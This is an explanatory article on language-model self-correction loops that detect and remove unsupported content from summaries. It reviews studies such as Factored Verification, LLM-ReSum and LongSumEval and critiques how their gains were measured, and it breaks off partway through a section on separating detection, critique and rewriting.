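# Language models that correct their own summaries to remove unsupported content

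## Unsupported statements in summaries and the loop that removes them

An *extractive* summariser copies important sentences from a document, while an *abstractive* summariser writes new ones. Large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) normally write abstractive summaries. These read well, but a rephrased sentence can state something the original did not. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of the field, says abstractive summaries are more prone to false information than extractive ones because they paraphrase.

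*Unsupported content*, usually called *hallucination*, is anything in a summary that the source document contradicts, or neither states nor implies. One remedy is a *correction loop*, in which a language model compares a draft summary with the document, lists the unsupported statements and rewrites the draft without them. When a single model does all of this to its own draft, the procedure is called *self-correction*.

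Language models still put unsupported content in their summaries, though less often than they used to. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC news articles. Every system they tested put unsupported content into more than 70% of its summaries. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) labelled 2,044 summary sentences from a range of newer models. They judged about 6% of GPT-5's sentences unfaithful, compared with 3% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 32% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. With about five sentences per summary, and assuming that errors occur independently, a 6% rate per sentence means that roughly one summary in four contains an error.

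### Why a model errs with the document in front of it

Summarisation is a *closed-domain task*, meaning the model may use only the information it has been given. Because the model has all of that information, missing knowledge doesn't explain unsupported statements in its summaries, though it may explain why a chatbot gives the wrong date for an obscure battle. Researchers have proposed several other causes, none of which explains every case.

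The training examples are one cause of unsupported statements. Maynez and colleagues worked with a dataset that pairs each BBC article with the introductory sentence its journalist wrote, and treats that sentence as the correct summary. Journalists know things that are not in the body of the article, so 76.9% of these human-written summaries contained unsupported content. A model that learns to imitate them learns to add such content too. The training examples can't be the only cause, because the models also misstated information that was in the article. They did this in 17 to 20% of their summaries, compared with 7% of the journalists'.

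Facts that a model learned in training may also lead it to add unsupported statements. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), following earlier work by Sun and colleagues, describes two mechanisms: attention heads fail to retain the text they should copy, and feed-forward layers overwrite it with trained knowledge. Outright overwriting seems to happen only occasionally. In the same paper, four of the five models followed the text at least 94% of the time when they had a single text to go on and nothing prompted them to recall a competing fact.

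Long summaries can also become less faithful to the source toward the end. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, cut long summaries into fifths and scored each fifth against the source. For Llama 3.1 8B, summarising Wikipedia texts of about 3,000 tokens (word pieces), the average score fell from 0.75 in the first fifth to 0.58 in the last. They attribute the drop to the model attending more to its own output, and less to the document, as that output grows. Attention to the generated text rose steeply by the final sentence in Llama but stayed about level in Mistral 7B, whose scores also mostly held up. This correlation across two models is suggestive evidence at best.

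Summaries may also go wrong at the end because readers expect a conclusion there, and a model can easily add one that the source never drew. *From Single to Multi* (2024), which covers summaries of several documents at once, notes that GPT-4o and a Gemini model tended to close with one or two "takeaway" points. Position in the source also matters. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024) reports that summaries of long documents are less faithful to the middle of the source.

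### Faithful is not the same as true

A summary is *faithful* if the source document supports every statement in it. It is *factual* if every statement in it is true, whether or not the document supports it. People often confuse the two, but a summary of a news article can be either one without the other.

The text is a Wikinews report on the 2005 New Zealand general election, which Hu, Koppula and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Self Critique and Refinement for Faithful LLM Summarization*, use as an example. It gives Labour 50 seats and the National Party 49 in a House of 122, and adds that neither can govern without smaller parties. It also warns that 193,348 special votes remain to be counted. The official count later took one seat from National and left a House of 121. So four statements that might turn up in a summary come out like this:

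| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the document** | Labour won 50 seats. | National won 49 seats. (The final figure was 48.) |
| **Not supported by the document** | Helen Clark led the Labour Party. | Labour was one seat short of a majority. |

A loop that compares the summary only with the document can distinguish the rows of this table but not the columns. If it works perfectly, it deletes the mention of Helen Clark along with the made-up near-majority, and it leaves National's 49th seat in the summary.

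Maynez and colleagues thought that deleting a detail like Clark could be a loss. They argued that background knowledge can make a summary better, and that unsupported content is acceptable if it is factual. Their own data gave this idea little support at the time, since over 90% of the added material was wrong. In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) instead count a claim as hallucinated if the supplied sources do not back it, even when other sources would. This stricter rule seems right for someone who wants to know what a particular document contains. It is also the only rule that a checker can apply with just the document.

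### Contradictions, additions and omissions

Maynez and colleagues sorted errors by where the material came from. An *intrinsic* error misuses material from the document. For example, one article in their study covers Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London and mentions Sadiq Khan as a likely rival, but a model described Khan as a "former London mayor". An *extrinsic* error adds material from outside the document. Another model placed the same election in 2016, which is correct but does not appear in the article.

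The distinction is close to, but not quite the same as, the one between contradicting a document and adding to it. A third model called Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate". The words come from the article, so the error is intrinsic, yet the article doesn't rule the statement out. Ding and colleagues sort by logic instead. Write $D$ for the document, $E$ for knowledge of the outside world, $s$ for a sentence of the summary, and $\models$ for *entailment*, meaning that if the left side is true the right side must be. Then:

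- $s$ is **supported** if $D \models s$.
- $s$ is **contradicting** if $D \models \neg s$. A preview of a boxing-style title fight had José Aldo making the eighth defence of his belt against Conor McGregor, and the summary gave the eighth defence to McGregor.
- $s$ is **fabricated** if $D$ entails neither $s$ nor its negation, and adding $E$ does not yield $s$ either.
- $s$ is **out-dependent** if $D$ alone does not entail $s$ but $D$ and $E$ together do. A golf report mentioned Jack Nicklaus's green jackets, and the summary credited Nicklaus with Masters Tournament wins. One has to know that the jacket goes to the winner.

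They also keep a label for sentences that are ambiguous between these classes, which came to under 1%. Across all the models, 12% of sentences were fabricated and 9% out-dependent, with contradictions making up only about 3%. (The definitions assume that $D$ and $E$ never conflict, which sets aside the top right cell of the table above.)

A rewriter can fix a statement that contradicts the document by replacing it with what the document says. The document usually contains nothing that could replace a fabricated statement, so the only safe repair is to delete it.

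Omission is a separate problem from unsupported content. Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, annotated 192 summaries of conversations and distinguished incompleteness from hallucination, because what a summary should include depends on who wants it. By their strictest standard, under which any missing detail counts, 73.4% of the summaries were incomplete, but this mainly reflects the fact that summaries leave out details. *Coverage*, the share of the important content that a summary retains, is distinct from faithfulness and can conflict with it. A copy of a document's first sentence is perfectly faithful but almost useless as a summary, and a loop that checks only for unsupported statements can always pass its own check by deleting text.

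Omitting a qualification can make a statement in a summary unsupported. If a study found an effect in mice and the summary leaves out "in mice", the summary makes a broader claim than the study supports.

### Hard cases

The eighth title defence is a clear case, but many others are arguable. A loop needs a policy for these because the rewriter will try to remove whatever the checker flags.

Some unsupported statements in summaries are reasonable inferences. In an example from *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024), Greg and Betsy argue about who will fetch Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", which is very likely true, but neither speaker says it. People leave out what they both already know, so conversations are full of gaps, and a fluent model fills them. Such inferences made up about 38% of the errors by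 the two language models in the study, and 1% of those by BART, an older and smaller summariser. Ferracane and colleagues think some of these inferences are harmless or even useful, but they would be more concerned about a summary that diagnosed diabetes because a patient and a doctor had discussed blood sugar.

Published rules differ on what counts as unsupported. *TofuEval* (2024), a benchmark of dialogue summaries, exempts everyday common sense. George and Stuhlmüller count even a plausible guess as a hallucination if the source doesn't state it. For example, if the source describes a transport policy without giving its aim, a summary that says the policy was meant to promote sustainability contains a hallucination. When they asked non-expert contractors to evaluate academic claims, agreement on which ones were unsupported was only 38%.

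Slight exaggeration is harder to spot. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 model-written summaries with the original scientific texts to find conclusions the summaries had broadened. For example, a summary might extend a result from the patients in a trial to patients in general, or turn a finding into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened conclusions in 26 to 73% of cases. Asking for accuracy made ChatGPT-4o do this more often (60% against 45% on medical abstracts), though it helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The figures are high partly because the criteria are strict. Even changing "reduced" to "reduces" counts, and many readers would let that pass.

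The last type of error is reporting opinion as fact. *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2024) gives TofuEval's definition: the source mentions a proposition as somebody's opinion, and the summary asserts it as fact. Ramnath and colleagues found a broader version, in which the narrator presents whatever the speakers said as true, in 20.8% of their summaries. They left it out of their hallucination count because they regard it as tolerable when little is at stake. The error is usually easy to fix by attributing the claim to the speaker. For example, "The minister claims to have 17 votes" is faithful to a report of the claim, and it remains true even if the minister is wrong.

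### The loop, step by step

Details vary a good deal between systems, but the full form of the loop runs as follows.

1. **Draft.** A model writes a summary of the source document.
2. **Divide.** A model or a simple program splits the summary into units for checking.
3. **Check.** A *checker* compares each unit with the document and labels it supported or unsupported.
4. **Stop, or go on.** If the checker has found nothing unsupported, or the loop has reached its limit of rounds, the current summary is the output.
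5. **Criticise.** A model writes a *critique*: what is unsupported, ideally with the reason and a suggested repair.
6. **Rewrite.** A model revises the summary in light of the critique.
7. **Repeat** from step 2 with the new summary.

In their 2024 survey, *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, Pan, Saxon and colleagues reduce the correction loop to three parts. A generator maps the document $x$ to a summary $y$, a critic maps $x$ and $y$ to feedback $c$, and a refiner maps $x$, $y$ and $c$ to a new summary. One model can serve as all three, using a different prompt for each.

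The stopping rule in step 4 depends on the checker's verdict, which may be wrong. If the checker misses an error, the loop ends with the error still in the summary. The limit on rounds ends the loop when the checker keeps flagging something harmless or each rewrite introduces something new to flag. Quite a few published methods described as loops run steps 1 to 6 only once.

Every design has to settle the same handful of questions. Hu and colleagues and George and Stuhlmüller settled them like this:

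| Choice | Hu and colleagues | George and Stuhlmüller |
|---|---|---|
| Unit checked | Single facts; in a simpler variant, the whole summary | Sentences that cite a paper |
| Checker | The model that wrote the draft | The model that wrote the draft |
| Critique | List of unsupported facts; in the simpler variant, a bare verdict | A judgement and reasons for each unsupported sentence |
| Rewrite | As few changes as possible | Revision guided by the critiques |
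| Rounds | One | One |
| Use of the result | Training data, mainly | The corrected summary itself |

A long sentence in a summary may contain five facts, only one of them unsupported, and a verdict on the whole sentence doesn't identify which one. Many checkers could instead judge each *claim* separately. A claim is a single checkable statement, called "atomic" when it can't usefully be split further. Splitting sentences into claims adds a step, and a claim can lose the context needed to understand it.

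A model can correct its own summary without a second system, but Pan and colleagues point out that outside feedback can identify errors that the drafting model cannot recognise on its own. In the simpler variant of Hu and colleagues' method, the critique is just the sentence "The summary is unfaithful", and the rewriter has to find the error. A full rewrite may read better than a minimal edit, but each new sentence can introduce an error, whereas a minimal edit keeps what was already correct.

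### The New Zealand election, once round

Hu and colleagues mostly use rewritten summaries to train a model, but they also ran the same critique and rewrite directly on new documents, including the election report. They used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in every role.

The draft describes a Labour victory with 50 seats, "one seat short of a majority", gives National 49, and adds that both parties will need support from smaller ones. A majority in a House of 122 is 62, so Labour was twelve seats short. The report doesn't print the number 62, but it does give the size of the House, and the rest is arithmetic. So the draft contradicts its source. (The "one" may be Labour's one-seat lead over National, attached to the wrong thing. That is a guess.)

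Next the model splits the draft into facts and labels each one entailed, contradicted or neutral. The score is the share of facts that are not entailed, and any score above zero triggers a rewrite. For example, if the model listed seven facts and found only the one about the majority not entailed, the score would be 1/7. The paper's appendix prints the draft and the final text but not the critique between them. Since the text changed, the checker must have flagged something, most likely the majority claim and possibly the word "victory" as well.

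The rewriter then receives the document, the draft and the critique, with an instruction to change as little as possible. It replaces the false claim of a majority with a sentence, taken more or less directly from the report, saying that neither party can govern alone. But the new summary opens by calling the election "a tie between the Labour Party and the National Party", and in the same sentence gives them 50 and 49 seats.

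Detection seems to have worked, but step 6 failed. The rewriter was supposed to remove one clause, but it also reworded the opening and introduced the new error there. If "victory" was on the list of complaints, "tie" might be an overcorrection, but we can't tell without the critique. The error stayed in the output because step 7 was missing, so nothing checked the rewritten text. A second check would have compared the claim "the election was a tie" with a document that begins with the two unequal totals, which is an easy comparison. It is less certain that this particular model would have caught the error, since it had just written it.

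The rewrite keeps one small addition from the draft. It spells out "MMP", New Zealand's voting system, as "Mixed Member Proportional", where the report has only the initials. The addition is unsupported under the strict rule, but it is correct and helps readers outside New Zealand.

Another example in the same appendix fails at an earlier step. A Mexican minister, Luis Ernesto Derbez, was running for Secretary General of the 34-member Organization of American States, and claimed to have 17 of the 18 votes needed to win. The draft summary says he has the support of "17 out of 18 member states". Both numbers are in the source, but 18 is the number of votes needed to win, not the number of member states. The summary was unchanged after the critique and rewrite steps, most likely because the checker passed the claim and no rewrite took place. Extra rounds would not have helped, because Hu and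 colleagues ran the critique with beam search, which gives the same output for the same input.

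## Experiments in which a model checks and rewrites its own summary

Correction loops for summaries began in 2022, when Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, on about 100,000 examples of human feedback so that it could criticise and revise summaries. Self-Refine, published in 2023, requires no fine-tuning. It prompts a single model to draft a text, then comment on it and revise it several times.

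Later experiments also mostly use prompts alone. They count the unsupported statements in the summaries, run the check-and-rewrite loop, and count again. Checking summaries by hand is slow, so almost all the counts below come from a language model, often the same one that ran the loop.

### Checking one sentence at a time

George and Stuhlmüller's Factored Verification dates from 2023, so its error rates are history, but it is still one of the most informative experiments of this kind. George and Stuhlmüller took 200 search queries from Elicit, a research assistant for academic papers, with eight abstracts for each query. The model had to answer the query in a short summary and cite a paper for each claim. The loop then worked like this:

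1. Take each sentence that cites a paper, and show the model that sentence with only the abstracts it cites.
2. Ask for a critique and a verdict. A partly supported sentence counts as unsupported.
3. Throw away the critiques of supported sentences and join the others into one list, the "factored critique".
4. Give the model this list and ask it to correct the summary, leaving everything else unchanged.

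One of GPT-4's critiques concerned a summary of a 2002 study of British family doctors who held budgets for their patients' hospital care. The summary said the study found that these doctors secured shorter waiting times, but the abstract says only that the study investigated whether they did. George and Stuhlmüller think they would have missed many errors like this one without the critiques.

They first tested the checker as a detector, on a benchmark called HaluEval that pairs each document with two summaries, one of which contains a subtle hallucination. For this test they split each summary into $n$ claims, had the model give each claim a probability of being supported, and multiplied:

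$$P_{\text{summary}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_{\text{claim}_i}$$

If the product is below a threshold, the summary counts as hallucinated. (The paper says "greater than" here, which must be a mistake.) The formula assumes that errors in different claims are independent. It also gives long summaries low scores, since ten claims at 95% each multiply to only 0.60. ChatGPT didn't expose its probabilities, so its yes or no answers were used as ones and zeros, and a single "no" was enough to class the whole summary as hallucinated.

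GPT-4 got 76.2% of 4,000 test items right this way, where guessing would get about half. It got 75.5% when it simply reasoned about the whole summary, so splitting the summary into claims barely helped. ChatGPT improved more, from 61.2% to 71.2%. It got only 63.3% when it had to list and check all the claims in a single prompt, so the improvement seems to come from the separate calls.

The revision experiment doesn't use the formula. It just counts the sentences that the judging model calls unsupported:

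| Model | Unsupported per summary, before | After | Summaries with at least one, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 63.3% | 40.0% |
| ChatGPT (3.5) | 0.93 | 0.74 | 54.0% | 41.6% |
| Claude 2 | 2.32 | 1.43 | 83.0% | 71.5% |
| Claude Instant | 2.35 | 1.86 | 87.0% | 81.5% |

Every model improved but still had plenty of flagged sentences afterwards. George and Stuhlmüller didn't report how long the revised summaries were or how much they covered, so some of the improvement may come from deleting findings. Deleting citations could also contribute, because the judge only checks sentences that have them.

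They also tried plain self-correction, in which GPT-4 comments on its whole summary and then revises it. This made things worse, raising the count from 1.55 to 2.13. Splitting the summary into sentences may not explain the difference between the two methods, because their prompts also differ in other ways. Under the plain prompt, GPT-4 must give feedback that is "VERY harsh long and detailed", so it will probably find fault with sentences that are fine, and it must then act on every complaint. A less harsh prompt about the whole summary might have worked better.

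### When the critic also keeps the score

The 1.55 in that comparison doesn't match the 1.26 in the table, although both are supposed to describe GPT-4's first drafts. The paper's appendix explains most of the difference. GPT-4 counted 1.55 unsupported sentences per summary in its own drafts, ChatGPT counted 0.84 in the same drafts, and the main table averages the two judges' counts. But that average should be about 1.20. Averaging 1.55 with 0.97, ChatGPT's count for its own drafts, gives 1.26. The percentages follow the same pattern, so this looks like a copying error, which makes GPT-4's reported improvement slightly too large.

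The figures after revision are averages as well, and they mix self-correction with correction by the other model. The appendix separates the combinations:

| Draft by | Critic | Judge | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 1.55 | 0.51 | −67% |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 0.84 | 0.37 | −56% |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.45 | −49% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 0.97 | 0.66 | −32% |
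| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 1.55 | 1.19 | −23% |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 0.97 | 0.85 | −12% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.98 | +10% |

In the top four rows, the critic is also the judge, and the count of problems falls by a third to two thirds. In the bottom three, the judge is a different model, and the count falls by at most a quarter. This is roughly what one would expect, because removing whatever the critic flagged lowers the critic's own count even if the flagged sentences were fine. When ChatGPT corrected itself, it removed a third of the problems by its own count but none by GPT-4's. GPT-4 was the better detector on HaluEval, so its count is probably more accurate.

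The Claude results are better evidence for self-correction because a different model, ChatGPT, judged them. Each Claude model seems, from the description, to have criticised its own drafts. Claude 2's count fell by 38% and Claude Instant's by 21%.

George and Stuhlmüller knew that their judges made mistakes, so they checked about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts by hand. They agreed with every "supported" verdict and with 66% of the "unsupported" ones. They also admit to missing subtle errors without help, so their agreement on "supported" may be weaker evidence than it seems. They then multiplied all the reported counts by two thirds, which lowers GPT-4's from 1.26 and 0.69 to 0.84 and 0.46.

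Using the same factor before and after revision assumes that a third of the flags are false alarms in both cases, and there is little reason to think so. Suppose 100 drafts have 120 flags, 80 real and 40 false, and the rewriter fixes 60 of the real errors and leaves the harmless sentences alone. Multiplying the remaining 60 flags by two thirds gives 40 errors, but only 20 are left. If the rewriter instead changes every sentence flagged by mistake but fails to fix the difficult errors, nearly all the remaining flags are real, and two thirds is too low. Also, the factor comes from GPT-4's verdicts but is used to adjust the Claude counts too, and those come from ChatGPT's verdicts.

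### Rewriting only the low scorers

*LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop in which an evaluator model rates the whole summary from 1 to 5 on clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and explains each rating in a sentence or two. If any rating is below 4, the model receives the ratings and explanations and rewrites the summary. The prompt tells it to make sure that the new version scores at least 4 on everything. The loop ends when every rating is at least 4, or after three rounds. If no version has met that threshold by then, the loop returns the one whose lowest rating is highest.

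Average ratings across all summaries rose by 0.5% or less. For example, accuracy on CNN news articles rose from 4.49 to 4.51. Among summaries with low initial ratings, accuracy rose by about 33% on three of the five datasets, and coverage rose by 39% on Daily Mail articles. All of these ratings come from the same kind of model evaluator that guides the rewriting.

The gain over all summaries is tiny because nearly every draft scored at least 4 on every criterion, and the loop left those drafts unchanged. If accuracy rose by about one point for the low-scoring CNN drafts and by 0.02 for the whole set, the low-scoring drafts made up roughly 2% of the set.

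Nguyen and colleagues don't say how many summaries that was, but the averages give a hint. If the ratings were whole numbers, then a group of three summaries can only have averages that end in .00, .33 or .67. All the averages for the low scorers on PubMed, a set of medical papers, do. For the scientific papers from arXiv they all end in .00 or .50, as they would with two summaries. The largest gain in the whole table, 50% in clarity on arXiv, may well rest on two summaries. (Bigger groups could produce the same averages, but it would be quite a coincidence.)

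A bigger sample wouldn't fix the other problem, *regression to the mean*. When someone picks a group for its extreme scores, those scores are partly due to luck, which tends not to repeat.

Suppose that 100 summaries all deserve a 4, and the evaluator rates 98 of them correctly but gives the other two a 3 by mistake. The loop rewrites those two, and the new versions are exactly as good as the old ones. Because the evaluator is right 98% of the time, it will most likely give each of them a 4. If it does, the average for the two rewritten summaries rises from 3 to 4, a gain of 33%. The average over all 100 rises from 3.98 to 4.00, a gain of 0.5%, even though no summary has improved.

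Those are close to the published gains in accuracy. A loop that really repaired two bad summaries would give the same numbers, so the numbers don't show whether the loop achieved anything.

Nguyen and colleagues ran their evaluators at a temperature near zero so that the same text always gets the same rating. Ratings can still rise because of evaluator error, since a rewritten summary is a different text and the evaluator can misjudge it in a different way. The stopping rule adds to this problem because a rewrite that is rated too low by mistake gets another try, while a mistakenly high rating ends the loop. One could measure the effect by having a model reword the same low-scoring summaries without feedback and seeing how much their ratings rise.

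### What human readers preferred

Nguyen and colleagues also asked people, whose judgments are not affected by the evaluator's chance errors, to compare the summaries. The readers saw the source document with the first draft and the refined summary, without knowing which was which. The documents were 30 news articles, 30 scientific papers and 30 patents.

| Dimension | Preferred the refined version |
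|---|---|
| Coverage | 97% |
| Overall quality | 89% |
| Accuracy | 62% |
| Clarity | 46% |

The loop is good at adding what the draft left out, and readers' overall preference seems to have depended on coverage. The result for accuracy, the measure relevant to unsupported content, is much weaker. Readers judged the refined version more accurate 62% of the time. They could also call a tie, and the paper doesn't divide the other 38% into ties and losses, so it's hard to say how often the refined version was less accurate.

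The paper is unclear about how many readers there were. It describes three graduate students in the method but 29 annotators in the results, and gives exactly the same agreement statistic for both. It also reports 267 judgements on 89 documents (one submission was incomplete), which fits three readers.

A bigger puzzle is that Nguyen and colleagues chose the 90 documents at random. If the loop leaves about 98% of drafts unchanged, the two summaries should have been identical in nearly all of these pairs, and nobody could have preferred one of them 97% of the time. The drafts must have been worse than in the automatic experiment, or the loop must have rewritten them regardless of their ratings. Either way, the human study doesn't confirm the 33% figure.

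### Questions in place of ratings

The same team built a second loop with a much more specific critique. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongSumEval*, have a model write 6 to 12 questions about the document and try to answer them from the summary. The share it can answer is the coverage score. For consistency it goes the other way, writing 4 to 10 questions and answers from the summary and then answering the same questions from the document. If $s_i$ is the similarity between the two answers to question $i$, the score over $n$ questions is

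$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}(s_i > 0.6)\; s_i$$

where $\mathbb{1}(s_i > 0.6)$ is 1 if the similarity is above 0.6 and 0 otherwise. When two answers disagree, the rewriter gets the question along with the document's answer. This is far more useful than a 3 for accuracy, especially when the document is long and the rewriter would otherwise have to search it.

The weak point is the similarity measure, which was word overlap in the refinement experiment. "Labour won 50 seats" and "Labour won 49 seats" share three of their four words, so their similarity is 0.75 and the loop would treat them as the same answer.

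Here are the consistency scores. A low scorer is a summary that started below 0.73.

| Dataset | All summaries, before | After | Low scorers, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 0.820 | 0.875 | 0.582 | 0.858 |
| CNN | 0.757 | 0.807 | 0.561 | 0.762 |
| Daily Mail | 0.785 | 0.786 | 0.566 | 0.766 |
| PubMed | 0.762 | 0.796 | 0.518 | 0.752 |
| arXiv | 0.778 | 0.732 | 0.538 | 0.691 |

On the Daily Mail articles, the low scorers gained 0.20 and the average over all summaries gained 0.001. If both figures describe the same rewrites, then the better summaries lost what the worse ones gained. If a third of the summaries were low scorers, for instance, the other two thirds must have lost about 0.10 each. The spread of the scores didn't shrink either, with a standard deviation of 0.185 both before and after. It looks as though rewriting mostly reshuffled the scores, which is regression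 to the mean in real data. (The low scorers may have had a separate run with feedback aimed at consistency. In that case some of their gain could be real.)

Average scores over all summaries rose by between 4 and 7% on Patents, CNN and PubMed. Regression to the mean can't explain this rise, because nobody selected those summaries for their scores. But the scores come from the same measure that the loop itself uses.

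On arXiv, consistency fell by 6%. The loop addresses consistency only once coverage is good enough, so a rewriter that adds material from a very long paper has more chances to make mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues think something like this happened and suggest addressing consistency first, which seems sensible. They also recommend rewriting only low-scoring summaries, since those improved on both measures. That advice is less well supported, because low-scoring summaries would appear to improve even if the rewriting did nothing.

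Coverage rose on every dataset, by amounts ranging from 9% on Daily Mail to 40% on patents. These figures probably overstate the improvement, because the rewriter is given the questions that the draft couldn't answer, and the next evaluation most likely uses the same ones, as the question writer also runs at a temperature near zero. Human evaluators, who looked at the questions and answers but not the rewritten summaries, thought that only 60% of the question sets covered everything a summary should.

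### A critic with no particular target

In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) compared a refinement loop with a plain prompt, using GPT-4.1 on 100 documents from each of eight datasets. Both start from the same instructions, which tell the model not to introduce information that isn't in the text. In the loop, the model then scores its summary from 1 to 5, suggests things to add, remove, rephrase or shorten, and revises the summary. It repeats these steps until the score is 5 or it reaches the limit on rounds.

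The refined summaries were slightly closer to the human-written reference summaries but appeared less faithful to the source. Their score on SummaC, an automatic measure of whether the source entails each summary sentence, fell from 34.1 to 31.7 out of 100. Their score from AlignScore, a trained model with a similar purpose, fell from 72.2 to 60.1.

Most of the large drop in AlignScore comes from one dataset of news articles, CNN/DM, where the score fell from 83.5 to 8.5. Without CNN/DM, the average falls only from 70.6 to 67.8. Something probably went wrong in the CNN/DM scoring. In another arm of the study, GPT-4.1 wrote three summaries with the plain prompt and a model judge picked the best, and those summaries scored 6.4 on the same articles. Picking one of three plain summaries could hardly lower the score from 83.5 to 6.4. A third method adds to the doubt about the results, because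 its faithfulness scores with and without worked examples in the prompt are identical on all eight datasets.

The drop in SummaC is smaller but more believable. It appears on all eight datasets, both with and without two worked examples in the prompt. Faithfulness scores from a model judge did not drop. The plain summaries scored 4.97 out of 5 and the refined ones 4.99. But this judge gave almost everything close to full marks, while human readers, who didn't see the refined summaries, gave the plain ones 4.22.

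There was no particular reason to expect this loop to improve faithfulness, because its critic looks for anything that might make the summary better and its prompt doesn't mention unsupported statements. The critic must often have asked for more detail, since the refined summaries were longer, averaging 31.8% of the document's length against 28.9%. The critic in LLM-ReSum also had several things to look for, and readers noticed the better coverage much more than the better accuracy. Factored Verification, whose critic looked only for unsupported sentences, has the best evidence of removing them.

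### Is summarisation an exception?

Self-correction has a poor record on other tasks. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to correct their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback, and sometimes made them worse. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) takes the opposite view, while *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) attributes a "self-correction blind spot" to models.

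A 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found no reliable evidence that a model can improve its own best answer through prompting alone, at least on tasks in general. Many of the positive results had one of two flaws. Some experiments used the correct answer during correction, for example to avoid changing answers that were already right. Others started from a needlessly bad draft. In some of Self-Refine's tasks, the drafting prompt included examples with the wrong labels, while the correction prompt was fine. Such drafts are easy to improve, and a better drafting prompt would have produced the same improvement.

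Kamoi and colleagues identify feedback as the bottleneck in self-correction. Models can usually fix an error once someone has reliably pointed it out, but they are bad at finding their own errors. The exception is tasks whose answers can be split into parts that are easy to check separately. Their example is Chain-of-Verification, applied to requests such as naming politicians who were born in New York, where each name can be checked with a separate small question. George and Stuhlmüller describe Chain-of-Verification as effectively the same method as their own.

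There is a good case for treating summarisation as an exception, because the evidence is all in the prompt and most claims can be checked one at a time. The document doesn't count as outside feedback, since the model already had it when it wrote the draft, though a separately trained checker would count. But checking is a smaller task than writing. To summarise eight abstracts, the model has to keep track of all of them, while checking one sentence only requires reading the abstract it cites.

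The case for self-checking is strongest for material the model added without any basis in the source, since a checker that looks for support won't find any. It is weaker for misreadings, because a model that misread a passage while writing may well misread it again while checking, as probably happened with the minister's 17 votes in Hu and colleagues' example.

In a fair test of self-correction, the same model should write and criticise the draft, and a different judge should evaluate the result. In Factored Verification, only the results for Claude 2, Claude Instant and ChatGPT meet that standard. The two Claude models improved their summaries, but ChatGPT didn't. GPT-4 improved its summaries the most, but it was also their only judge.

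The model was told to write the first summaries in "varied and engaging language" and had no instruction to stay within the abstracts, while the correction prompts were all about accuracy. By Kamoi and colleagues' standard, this is a weak drafting prompt, and a stricter one might have produced some of the improvement without any correction. Yuan and Zhang used a stricter drafting prompt and their loop did not improve faithfulness, but their critic was not set up to check for it.

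Summarisation is probably an exception when the checker takes one claim at a time, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers. A convincing experiment would draft the summary with a strict prompt, check it claim by claim, have people or an unrelated model judge the result, and also measure coverage, and none of the experiments here does all of this.

These experiments also used models that are now old. George and Stuhlmüller used models from 2023, and both 2026 studies used open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters as evaluators. It isn't obvious which way stronger models would change the results. They should be better at checking, but the errors left in their drafts should also be harder to spot.

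Newer models may also do some checking in their hidden reasoning before they answer. In Yuan and Zhang's comparison, human readers gave GPT-5, a reasoning model, 4.42 for faithfulness, against 4.22 for GPT-4.1 with the plain prompt. But when Yuan and Zhang increased GPT-5's reasoning effort on three of the datasets, its faithfulness scores fell. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were mixed.

A refinement loop uses several model calls per summary, and Kamoi and colleagues point out that researchers seldom compare it with other ways of using those calls. Yuan and Zhang compared the loop with picking the best of three drafts. The two methods scored almost the same, both in word overlap with the reference summaries (19.9 for best-of-three, 19.8 for the loop) and on SummaC (31.0 and 31.7). A single plain draft scored higher than both on SummaC, at 34.1.

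## Experiments that separate detection, critique and rewriting

When a correction loop leaves an error in a summary, the checker may have missed it, the critique may have misdescribed it, or the rewriter may have failed to fix it. Scoring the summary before and after correction doesn't show which step failed, so some researchers have tested the steps separately. Their results mostly fit Kamoi and colleagues' finding on other tasks that models are much better at fixing an error someone has pointed out than at noticing it.

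Being good at noticing errors doesn't seem to follow from being a strong model in general. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), which covers tasks other than summarisation, reports that a Claude model detected only 10% of its own errors while the much older GPT-3.5 detected 82%. (A model that called everything wrong would detect 100%, so a detection rate means little without a rate of false alarms.)

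### Detect, Critique, Refine

Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, gave detection to a separate model. Their pipeline works like this:

1. **Detect.** MiniCheck, a small model trained to judge whether a document supports a sentence, checks each sentence of the summary. If they all pass, the summary stays as it is.
2. **Critique.** For each sentence that fails, a language model quotes the faulty words, explains what is wrong with them and suggests a replacement.
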